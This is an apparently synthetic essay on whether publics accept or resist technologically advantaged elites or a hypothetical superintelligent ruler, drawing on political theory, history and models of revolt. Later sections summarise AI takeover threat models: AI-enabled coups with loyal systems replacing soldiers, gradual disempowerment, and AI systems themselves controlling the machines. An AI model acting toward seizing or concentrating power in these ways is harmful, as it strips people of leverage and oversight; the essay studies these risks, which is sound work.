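# How publics respond to technologically advantaged elites and far more capable intelligences

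## The question and the terms it needs

People have often lived under rulers with better tools than their own, whether a foreign power with better weapons or a small group at home that controls a technology everyone else depends on. Rule by an intelligence far more capable than any human is still hypothetical, so all the evidence on how publics would respond to it is indirect. Historians, sociologists, political theorists and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have each studied parts of the question of whether ordinary people accept such rulers or resist them.

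"Would people resist?" combines two questions, whether people would want to resist and whether their resistance would have any effect. An invented town shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose a company installs a control system that runs a town's waterworks, directs its police patrols and assigns shifts at its one large factory. After ten years, nobody in the town can run any of these by hand. The residents resent the arrangement, but the pumps still need forty local mechanics, so when the mechanics walk out, the company has to bargain. If the company then buys machines that repair the pumps, the residents resent the arrangement just as much, but a walkout no longer puts pressure on the company. Walkouts may eventually stop, since few people keep up a protest they expect to lose.

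The residents may also like the arrangement, since the water is clean and the burglaries have stopped. As long as the pumps need mechanics, the company has to behave well to keep ruling, because a town that turned against it could punish it. If the pumps run without workers, daily life looks the same, but the residents' disapproval would have no effect. Some philosophers object to this second situation even while things go well. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's view of domination to a superintelligent governor. In Pettit's view, a ruler dominates people if it has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, whether or not it ever does.

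Wanting to resist differs from being able to, but each affects the other. Held (1989), in *Political Theory and the Modern State*, argues that people with deep misgivings about their institutions often stay quiet because they see no plausible alternative. They may also misjudge their own strength. The forty mechanics, for example, might never walk out because they wrongly believe the company has replacements ready.

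### Rulers, resistance and leverage

A technological asymmetry is a gap in tools, weapons or knowledge large enough that one side can do things the other cannot soon counter or copy. A better rifle, for example, gives no lasting power over people who can buy the same rifle next year. A technologically advantaged elite is a small group whose power over others rests largely on controlling technology that the others lack. The owners of the town's control system are such an elite, but a rich family is one only if its money has bought it that kind of control.

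Superintelligence means an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. *Hyper-intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, gives a widely cited version of this definition. A program that beats everyone at only a limited set of tasks does not qualify. Superintelligence in this sense remains hypothetical.

Resistance is action meant to block, weaken or remove a ruler or a technology, from foot-dragging and voting to revolt. Much of it never makes the news, as when a factory worker slows down or a resident feeds the patrol system false reports. The target also varies, since a resident may want to remove the owners but keep the control system. In *Political Acceptance as an Alternative or Complement to Political Legitimacy*, Betancourt and Ponce similarly distinguish people's acceptance of a political system from their acceptance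 of a regime.

Leverage is what people can withhold or threaten that a ruler needs, such as labour, taxes, military service or votes. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the idea a compact form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship, so that "X has power" means little until one adds over whom. He set the power of A over B equal to the dependence of B on A, and the reverse:

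P_ab = D_ba

P_ba = D_ab

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things that A can provide or deny. It falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. The equations give only the direction of each effect, because Emerson left the exact function to empirical work. If A is the company and B is the residents, the residents' leverage is D_ab, the company's dependence on them. This leverage falls when repair machines give the company another source of labour, even though nobody in the town has become more or less angry.

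Emerson also derived four ways a lopsided relationship can move back toward balance. The residents can want less of what the company supplies. They can get it elsewhere, by digging wells or finding other employers. They can make the company want more from them, for instance by giving its owners honour. Or they can close off the company's alternatives, as the mechanics do if every mechanic in the region joins one union. The last two work only on a ruler who wants something from the ruled. If the ruler needed nobody, the residents could only want less or look elsewhere, and a ruler with enough force could stop them from looking elsewhere.

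Leverage need not come from wealth or weapons. In *Can Power from Below Change the World?*, Piven (2008) criticizes the usual sociological account, which explains power by the resources people hold, such as money, prestige and control of armies. Those resources collect at the top of a society, so on that account people at the bottom should hardly ever win anything, but Piven points out that they sometimes do. She explains this with a theory of "interdependent power". Striking mechanics, for example, have this kind of power because their company needs working pumps.

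### Telling acceptance from acquiescence

Acceptance means going along with a ruler because one thinks the rule is right or beneficial. Acquiescence means going along because resisting seems futile or likely to bring too much hardship, whatever one thinks of the rule. In the town, people behave the same way in either case. They pay their bills, turn up for their shifts and don't protest in the square in front of the company's office.

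Held divides obedience more finely, into seven grounds. People may obey because they have no choice, because they have always done so, or because they do not care either way. They may dislike the situation but be unable to imagine it being different, which he calls pragmatic acquiescence, or dislike it but go along to secure some end, which he calls instrumental acceptance. They may also think obedience is right given what they now know. The seventh ground is an ideal case, which nobody is likely to reach, in which people think obedience is right with full knowledge and after hearing everyone else's circumstances.

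Held reserves the word "legitimacy" for obedience that people think is right. Acceptance, as defined above, also includes people who go along for the benefits. Held leaves them out because they tolerate the rule for the sake of something else, and if they don't get it, they will probably like the rule even less. Habit and indifference count as neither acceptance nor acquiescence. A resident who has never thought about the control system is simply not resisting, and any public may include many people like that.

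The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a ruler is legitimate if the governed believe the ruler is entitled to obedience. In the normative sense, the ruler must actually be entitled to it. Philosophers disagree about whether submission alone can make a ruler legitimate in the normative sense. Thomas Hobbes thought that people who promise to obey a power that threatens them create a sovereign as legitimate as one they set up by agreement. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without consent. Predicting resistance requires the descriptive sense, because people act on what they believe about a ruler.

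The most direct way for an observer to tell whether a town accepts or merely acquiesces is to remove the threat. If the company withdraws the patrols and convinces residents that nobody will suffer for disobeying, people who went along out of fear should stop. But residents who suspect a trap will keep obeying, and the observer will mistake their caution for approval.

Voting by secret ballot takes less courage. It avoids what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which is misstating one's views in public because of social or political pressure. But voters must trust that the ballot is secret, which is hard if the control system also counts the votes. The ballot must also offer a real alternative, because someone who cannot picture the town without the system may vote to keep it without being any happier with it.

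One can also offer people an exit by paying for their move to a town without the system and finding them work there. Emerson's point about costs applies here, because people stay for a house, a school or an elderly parent. Staying is therefore weak evidence of approval unless the offer covers most of what they would lose by leaving.

All of these tests can come too late. Emerson uses the term "cost reduction" for a process in which the weaker party changes its own values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. A resident who gave in at forty because she saw no way out may sincerely approve at sixty, and a ballot held then would record real acceptance. Whether that acceptance should count as much as approval she reached freely is a separate question. *Critical Responsiveness*, an essay on legitimacy, proposes filtering the preferences of the ruled by examining how they came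 to believe in the ruler.

Apparent quiet can also hide resistance. The political sociologist John Gaventa studied a poor Appalachian mining valley to find out why glaring inequality met with so little revolt. In *Beyond the Prepositions*, Gaventa (2020) reports that on revisiting this work he was struck by dozens of examples of organising and resistance, some newer than his research and others that he had not observed at the time. A ruler's own records will probably miss more than Gaventa did, since he was looking for rebellion.

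### An elite with better tools, and a more capable intelligence

It matters a great deal for most purposes whether the company or the control system ruled the town, though it has made little difference so far.

The company's owners are people who want money, safety and the good opinion of others, and the residents can guess this because they want much the same. The owners also need other humans, if only as customers, guards and engineers, and some of those humans live in the town. A superintelligence might share none of these motives, and it might need no one, at least once it could maintain its own machines. It might also out-argue everyone. If a ruler can persuade anybody of anything, people's acceptance of its rule is poor evidence that they are well governed.

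Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar mental abilities. Central bankers know more than the legislators who question them, but the gap is limited. If a central bank explains itself badly, it may still have to answer to a committee, and politicians can still replace its governor. These checks work separately, so one can fail while the others hold. Rost calls the gap radical once overseers can no longer judge the ruler's performance for themselves. All the checks weaken together at that point because each depends on that ability.

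He also distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Courts in Wisconsin use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether an offender will commit further crimes. COMPAS is opaque because its developer claims its workings as a trade secret, but it is a simple statistical model that a judge could understand if the developer published it. A superintelligence's reasoning might be incomprehensible to humans even if they could see every step. The COMPAS case also illustrates the difference between taking advice and delegating, which means handing a decision to a machine or an expert. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult the score but not to let it determine the sentence, a distinction that holds only while the judge can form an independent view.

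Rost's argument is conceptual and concerns whether such authority could be justified. People might happily obey a ruler they cannot understand, as many patients do with a surgeon. He assumes a single system that at least tries to carry out its mandate, and grants that several systems checking one another could change some of his conclusions.

An elite that commanded an obedient superintelligence would fall between the two cases. Its motives would be human and familiar, but it might no longer need other humans, so in terms of leverage it would resemble the machine.

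Because of this difference, the two cases draw on different parts of history. Conquest and colonial rule bear mainly on the elite case. The conquerors were human and usually needed local porters, soldiers and taxpayers, so they relied on what historians call collaboration, the cooperation of local people with an outside power for their own reasons. The elite case also draws on statistical studies of rebellion, theories that link the cost of weapons to despotism, and research on alien rule, the sociologist Michael Hechter's term for government by people whom the governed regard as outsiders. First meetings with strangers whose powers nobody could explain are closer to the superintelligence case, because people had to decide how to act before they knew what they were facing. The likeness is only partial, since the strangers fell ill, quarrelled and made mistakes, and in time people learned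 how their tools worked.

### Which public?

"The public" always includes people with different interests, histories and knowledge. In the town, a pensioner who has clean water for the first time in years has gained from the system, while the dispatcher whose job it took has lost. A neighbourhood that the former police treated badly may welcome the automated patrols, more because it dislikes those police than because it likes the company. The few residents who understand the system may fear or trust it for reasons that have not occurred to anyone else.

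The people willing to resist may also not be the ones with leverage. The dismissed dispatcher has good reason to resist but no longer has any work to withhold. The mechanics could stop the pumps tomorrow, so the company pays them well, which gives them less reason to resist. A survey showing that most of the town opposed the system would therefore be weak evidence that the system was in danger.

Averages hide such differences, so it matters whom researchers ask and whether they report the groups separately. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters in the United States the same questions about 18 possible harms from AI and compared their answers. They also caution that such perceptions can change.

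### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers both willingness and leverage for both kinds of ruler. The table shows what each kind of evidence is good for and where it is weakest.

| Kind of evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mechanisms that one can apply to a ruler nobody has yet met | Assumptions drawn from human rulers may fail for a machine |
| Historical cases | Real rulers and real stakes, with outcomes over decades | Every ruler was human, and quiet resistance left few records |
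| Statistical studies | Many conflicts at once, so that one famous revolt cannot settle the matter | Datasets capture open revolt better than foot-dragging, and correlation may not mean cause |
| Experiments | Researchers can change one thing at a time, such as whether a machine or a person gives the order | Low stakes, short sessions and machines far weaker than a superintelligence |
| Surveys | Direct answers about AI, group by group | Respondents are guessing about a situation they have never been in, and opinions shift, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution |
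| Observed conduct | Choices that cost people something | Present AI systems and their owners only partly resemble either kind of ruler |

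## Theories of how advanced tools concentrate power

### Costly weapons and large armies

Theories of how tools concentrate power began largely with weapons. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), the novelist George Orwell complained that newspapers explained the physics of the new bomb but hardly ever asked how hard it was to make. He argued that this mattered because despotism tends to follow when the most important weapon of a period is expensive or takes heavy industry to build, while ordinary people have a chance of resisting it when almost anyone can make the weapon. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

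Orwell's main evidence was the history of firearms. The flintlock musket worked fairly well and gunsmiths almost anywhere could make it, which in his view made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries made it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Abyssinians could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Later weapons required more and more industrial capacity. Orwell counted five states able to fight a major war in 1939 and three in 1945. He expected the states with atomic bombs to leave one another alone and to threaten people who could not retaliate.

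That forecast did badly. Most colonies became independent over the next thirty years, and von Knebel (2026) points out in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, that more people now live under democratic governments than ever before. One reason may be that a government cannot use an atomic bomb to police a city it wants to keep.

Private gun ownership is a poor test of Orwell's rule because rifles are no longer the dominant weapon. Von Knebel reports little correlation across countries between democracy and a heavily armed citizenry. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and rebels still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. But Orwell would have expected rifles to achieve little against jets and tanks. Earlier history is harder to reconcile with his rule. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) notes that nearly all states were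 dictatorships until the past couple of centuries. For much of that earlier period ordinary people could make spears and bows, and England's kings ruled over longbowmen for centuries.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that social hierarchy flattens when a state needs a large share of its population under arms. He called this share the military participation ratio. A state that needs most of its men as soldiers has to keep them willing to fight, and it cannot easily disarm them afterwards. Where a few specialists do all the fighting, they can take much more from everyone else. Andreski thought economic power ultimately came from force, and History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes him as saying that military organisation shapes society mainly by distributing "the ability to use violence".

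The cost of weapons affects the ratio. Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert (2011), in *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies*, modelled a society of hereditary warriors and peasants, and defined the ratio slightly differently, as warriors divided by peasants. Warriors pay extra to train and equip their children, so if horses and armour become more expensive, a warrior family needs a higher income to raise enough children to replace itself. In the long run there are fewer warriors per peasant, and each warrior is richer. Andreski's historical survey found the same pattern.

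Peasants in this model gain nothing lasting from abolishing the warriors. They eat better for a while, their numbers grow, and income per head falls back to where it was. That result depends on families having more children whenever they can afford them, so it has little relevance to modern societies.

Evidence from ancient Greece gives Andreski's theory mixed support. Scheidel (2005), in *Military commitments and political bargaining in ancient Greece*, traces how Athens widened political participation as its military needs grew. Around the time the Athenians drove out a Spartan garrison, in 508/7 BCE, the reformer Kleisthenes reorganised the citizens into districts that also raised troops. In 482 Athens built 100 more warships, which needed poor citizens to row them, and twenty years later its aristocratic council lost most of its power. But Corinth, whose government was apparently fairly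 oligarchic, sent 40 warships against Persia, crewed by about 8,000 men in total. The small island of Aegina, probably also an oligarchy, had up to 70. The Greek evidence is also hard to interpret because foreign powers played a part in 204 of 283 recorded episodes of civil strife in the fifth and fourth centuries BCE.

Military service also doesn't reward everyone equally. Yagil Levy defines "convertibility" as a group's ability to turn the power it gains from service into civilian rewards such as rights. He treats the participation ratio as one of five variables that affect convertibility.

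### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Large armies may give ordinary people leverage. Many scholars credit the French Revolution, and its idea of a whole nation in arms, with leading states to raise them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested a technological explanation against this one, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, armies mostly ate what they found along the way, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could bring food and munitions, and the telegraph let generals command such numbers. In the late twentieth century, guided weapons let states strike distant targets without sending masses of men.

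The study covers 443 cases of a great power at war in a given year. It tests for jumps at three dates, allowing for fixed differences between countries. Two of these dates are 1859, when France made the first significant military use of railways, and around 1970, when effective cruise missiles arrived.

| Date | Change in army size | Change in share of population mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| 1789, French Revolution | 24,000 fewer (not statistically significant) | 0.3 percentage points more (not statistically significant) |
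| 1859, military railways | 2.03 million more | 2.1 points more |
| 1970, cruise missiles | 1.17 million fewer | 2.0 points fewer |

For comparison, great powers at war in the eighteenth century had on average 1.6% of their population under arms.

Other things also changed around these dates, so the study measured railways directly. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. With track length included, the 1859 jump in army size shrank to about a tenth of the earlier estimate and was no longer statistically significant. The jump in the share of people mobilised fell only from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points and stayed significant. Acquiring cruise missiles was associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in that share.

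States might have built railways because they already wanted large armies. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track. They have no similar reply for missiles, and great powers fought few wars after 1970. Their results change little when World War I is left out, but are affected when both world wars are.

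The railway finding fits poorly with Orwell's argument. Rail networks require enormous amounts of money and industry, yet they made ordinary men more necessary to their rulers by turning millions of them into usable soldiers. The effect depended on whether the tool required many people or did their work for them. In Emerson's terms, rulers became more dependent on the ruled with railways and less dependent with guided missiles.

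Von Knebel partly explains how army size affects political rights. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they gave soldiers political rights, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. But if mass armies had been the main support of democracy, democracy should have retreated after 1970. Instead it spread for decades, although von Knebel also cites a count of 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023. Democracy probably had some other support, such as governments' need for workers and taxpayers.

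### Bargaining under the threat of revolt

People can also threaten to overthrow the elite and take what it owns. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on this threat in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006).

The simplest version has a rich elite and a poor majority. The elite receives a share θ of all income. If the poor revolt, they win and divide everything among themselves, but the revolt destroys a share μ. The poor gain by revolting if what survives is more than they have now:

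1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ

Acemoglu and Robinson call this the revolution constraint. Suppose mean income is 100, 90% of people are poor, and the elite's share of income, θ, is 0.6. The poor share the other 40%, so each gets 40 / 0.9 = 44.4. If a revolt would destroy 40% of income, each poor person would get 60 / 0.9 = 66.7 by revolting. The elite must therefore hand over 22.2 per poor person to prevent it. If a revolt would destroy 70%, each would get only 33.3, and the elite can keep everything it has.

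New technology can raise θ and μ together. Machines that replace workers move income from wages to the machines' owners, which raises θ. They may also raise μ, for instance if the economy comes to depend on equipment that fighting would wreck or that its owners could disable before losing it. The table adds some higher values.

| θ | μ | Poor person's income now | Income after revolt | Concession needed |
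|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 22.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 44.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 0 |

In the last row the poor have a quarter of what they had in the first, so they have far more to resent, but the elite need not concede anything. A higher θ gives people more reason to revolt, while a higher μ weakens their threat. As long as μ stays low, growing inequality does not leave the poor worse off in this model, because the elite has to make up the difference. The poor end up with 66.7 in both the first row and the third.

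Automated policing and surveillance, including the facial recognition that Chinese authorities have used, could work differently, by making revolt more likely to fail. If a revolt succeeds with probability p and failed rebels are left with nothing, the poor gain on average only if p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ. With the numbers in the first row, revolt leaves the poor worse off on average when p is below two-thirds.

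Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why elites gave people votes instead of buying peace with money. They argue that the threat of revolt comes and goes. A crowd that could seize the capital this year may be back at work next year, and the elite could then stop paying, so the poor do not trust a promise of future payments. A vote is harder to take back, and it lets the majority set taxes after the threat has passed. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

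Von Knebel repeats that remark but doubts that fear of being overthrown was the main cause of democracy. He gives more weight to rulers' need for soldiers and educated workers, and to falling inequality, which made redistribution less frightening to the rich. The simple model also treats each side as a single actor, so it leaves out the difficulty of coordinating a revolt and conflicts within the elite.

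### How many supporters a ruler must reward

A ruler with nothing to fear from the public may still have to fear the generals. This idea is central to selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy and a few officers in a military dictatorship.

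The size of the coalition affects how a ruler spends money. A leader with 1 million to spend on staying in power could give ten generals 100,000 each. Divided among 500,000 voters, the same sum comes to 2 each, so the leader does better to build a road or a water supply that all of them can use. The theory therefore predicts that rulers with large coalitions will provide more public goods, even if they care no more about the public than dictators do.

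Loyalty depends on the size of the coalition relative to the selectorate. A supporter who helps a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. If that coalition will have 10 members from a selectorate of 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 100, and most supporters will stay loyal for modest rewards. If it will have 500, the chance is 1 in 2, and the leader has to work harder to keep them.

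Machines could shrink the coalition a ruler depends on. If a ruler needs 200 officers to control an army and automation lets 20 do it, those 20 would become very secure and probably very rich. The other 180 would lose their leverage over the ruler, which gives them a strong reason to block the change while they still can.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) found that many of the original statistical results did not hold once they controlled properly for democracy. Coalition size may partly be a measure of how democratic a country is.

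### The argument that AI removes popular leverage

Several recent works combine these ideas and apply them to AI. Garfinkel thinks democracy may belong to a period between industrialisation and widespread automation. He argues that industry made elites less afraid of voters. A government can divide an estate among farmers, but dividing a car factory may ruin it, and the owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from schools that trained their workers, while crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains made unrest more dangerous to them. Garfinkel thinks automation could reverse much of this.

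Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a faster route to concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to help. If AI systems loyal to one person could replace them, a very small group might seize a state, and strikes and civil disobedience might no longer stop the takeover.

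Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government funded by oil revenue has less need to tax its citizens or invest in them. Drago and Laine expect firms and governments that rely on AI labour to have the same incentive to neglect people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone planning a takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work, spending and thought. As AI supplies more of these, the pressure to serve people weakens, and a change in one area can speed up changes in the others. For example, a state that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can then get rules that favour further automation. The people at the top might eventually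 lose control too, so the theory covers rule by a superintelligence as well as by an elite.

These accounts differ in detail but share most of an argument:

1. Rulers share power or treat people well largely because they need people's work, taxes and military service, or fear their revolt.
2. AI and robots will become able to do this work, including soldiering and policing, more cheaply than people.
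3. Governments, armies and firms will actually replace people with them.
4. A few people, or the AI systems themselves, will control the machines.

If all of this holds, a general strike stops nothing and a crowd in the square faces guards it cannot persuade to change sides.

#### Do rulers share power because they need people?

The oligarchies of Corinth and Aegina raised large navies without giving their crews much say, so a government's need for people does not by itself give them rights. Democracies have also survived after their governments came to need people less. Norway was an established democracy when it found large oil deposits in 1969 and still is one, while the oil-rich Gulf monarchies remained authoritarian. Institutions can apparently outlast the incentives that created them, at least for some decades.

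Norway is only a partial answer, because its government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and police. No oil state has ever been able to dispense with nearly all its workers. Garfinkel himself puts limited trust in the economic theory, which leaves out culture and cannot explain many cases on its own. He is pessimistic partly because two centuries of democracy is a short run after five thousand years of mostly dictatorship, and other two-century trends have reversed.

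#### Could machines do the work?

Forethought said in 2025 that its scenarios required AI far beyond what then existed. They also require physical labour. The report cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, a cost that might fall below $1 with mass production, but adds that building robots that can match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

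The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The program AlphaZero could learn board games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because any mistake on the road can hurt someone. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so a machine cannot simply read it. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

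People in those jobs would have leverage, like the mechanics in the town whose pumps still needed repair, but only as long as machines cannot supervise other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict what comes after the world they describe, and they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Their objection therefore applies much more to the coming decades than to a ruler that exceeds humans at nearly everything.

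#### Would institutions replace people quickly?

New technology often spreads slowly even when it works. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as tools that score criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

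Those figures are now two years old, and they describe people choosing a tool for their own work, whereas a ruler replacing a police force would be choosing for others. Safety regulation slows adoption in hospitals, but a government that wanted loyal machines could rewrite the regulations. Forethought adds that armies may rush to automate if they fear a rival will do it first.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt a sudden coup in the near future. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit and his co-authors' argument, which allows for decades of small steps. But slow adoption does give people time to bargain while employers and governments still need them.

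#### Would control stay with a few?

Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, though it might also have brought back barbarism. AI is hard to classify as cheap or expensive. Training a leading system costs enormous sums, as building a battleship does, but anyone who obtains the finished system can copy it cheaply. If capable systems spread as rifles did, a ruler's subjects could also use them to organise, expose abuses or run their own services.

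However, each copy of an AI system needs computers to run on, so whoever owns the most computers can run the most copies. Forethought also expects that once AI can do AI research, the leading project could pull further ahead of its rivals. The public might then have only last year's system to use against this year's, and could be badly outmatched.

The people at the top may not stay united, because company heads, generals and politicians all have reason to fear that one of them will get sole control. Forethought points out that a coup leader could later replace even close allies with machines, which gives those allies a reason to refuse to help at the start. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

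Rivalry between elite factions protects the public best when one side needs the public's support. A faction that lacks soldiers or money may offer people rights in return for help, as Greek oligarchs did when they let commoners into politics in wartime. If every faction has its own machines, the factions can fight or bargain among themselves and offer the public nothing.

#### Who decides what the technology does?

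Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the effects of new technology are not fixed in advance. In their view, people can use the same scientific knowledge to build machines that replace workers or machines that make them more useful, and the choice depends on who has power at the time. During the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, factory owners took most of the gains and wages hardly rose. Wages rose later in the nineteenth century, as new industries created new kinds of work and workers gained unions and votes.

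Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI to strain democracies by widening the gap between most workers and those with capital or rare skills. But he thinks economic growth, together with governments able to respond, may reduce the damage.

These replies work best while the public still has leverage. British workers could push for unions and votes because factories needed their labor. If AI reduces that need each year, the public has reason to bargain early, and the machines' owners have reason to wait. By Acemoglu and Robinson's logic, people whose threat is fading should ask for something hard to take back, as the vote was. But elites have so far needed willing soldiers and police to enforce the cancellation of an election. If a government no longer needed them, the vote would be easier to take back.

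## Theories of when people accept or resist rulers

### Why discontented people may not revolt

In Acemoglu and Robinson's revolution constraint, the poor revolt whenever they would gain from it as a group. But people decide individually, and each has a reason to leave the risk to others, a problem the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a revolt lowers everybody's taxes, people who stayed home benefit as much as those who risked prison, and one more participant hardly changes the chance of success.

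The risk to each person also depends on how many others take part, since police can arrest a lone protester far more easily than a member of a large crowd. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a model on this fact. A person's threshold is the number of others they would have to see rioting before the benefits of joining began to exceed the costs and they joined in. The threshold is 0 for someone who would riot alone and 80 for someone who would join only after 80 others had.

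Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds running from 0 to 99. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and that brings in the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

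The general rule is that the share of people rioting at one moment determines the share at the next:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, where r is the share of people rioting. In a crowd of 100, everyone riots only if, for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The second crowd fails this test at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

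Even very strong discontent may not lead to collective action. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the example of a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person would riot if at least one other person did. No riot starts because nobody will go first.

Thresholds in a real crowd are more likely to cluster around an average, but Granovetter found that a small change in their spread can still change the outcome abruptly. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the riot stalls at about four people. With a standard deviation of 12.5, nearly everyone joins.

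Macy and Evtushenko dropped the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, people made the "wrong" choice about 3% of the time on average, joining too early or holding back too long. They drew the thresholds for 100 groups of 100 people from a bell curve close to Granovetter's tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With errors, every riot reached everyone within 25 rounds, because someone who joined too early could fill a gap in the chain. Groups of 1,000 took ten rounds, while groups of ten remained hard to predict. Errors could also start a riot in a group that had no instigator.

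These are simulations, and real people may make fewer such errors when a mistake could get them shot. But the simulations suggest that a ruler cannot rely on jailing or bribing a few likely instigators, since in a large population someone else may start by accident. A ruler who controls the news and the phones can instead stop people from seeing that anyone has joined, so that those who would march with a thousand others stay at home because they do not know about them.

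### Hidden opinions and surprising revolutions

Granovetter took people's preferences as given, whereas Kuran studied how people hide them, which he called preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models people choosing whether to publicly back the government or the opposition, based on reputation and integrity. Reputation is the rewards and punishments they get from others, which favour a side more as more people join it. Integrity matters because people suffer when they support something they privately oppose. When choosing a side, they ignore how a change of government would affect them, since one person's voice hardly influences whether it happens.

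Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and let S be the share of people they expect to back the opposition in public. In a simplified version, reputation and integrity both rise in a straight line, and integrity counts twice as much as reputation. The person then sides with the opposition if:

S + 2x > (1 − S) + 2(1 − x), which is the same as S > 1.5 − 2x

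Suppose every resident of a town has x = 0.7, so that all of them would vote against the ruler in a secret ballot. Each will speak out only if they expect more than 10% of the others to do so. If they all expect 5%, they will all publicly support a ruler they privately oppose. A rumour that 20% have publicly turned against the ruler could lead everyone to speak out, although nobody's private opinion has changed.

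People in such a town have trouble correcting their expectations because their neighbours are pretending too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing about Kuran's work, quotes a former Nazi on what ordinary Germans thought under Hitler: "Opposition? How would anybody know?"

Kuran used the model to explain why some revolutions surprised almost everyone. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, expected his own generation to die before Russia had its revolution, and the tsar fell shortly afterwards. Louis XVI thought the French middle class was his strongest base of support.

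Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising by hiding their dislike of communist rule. The theory predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world.

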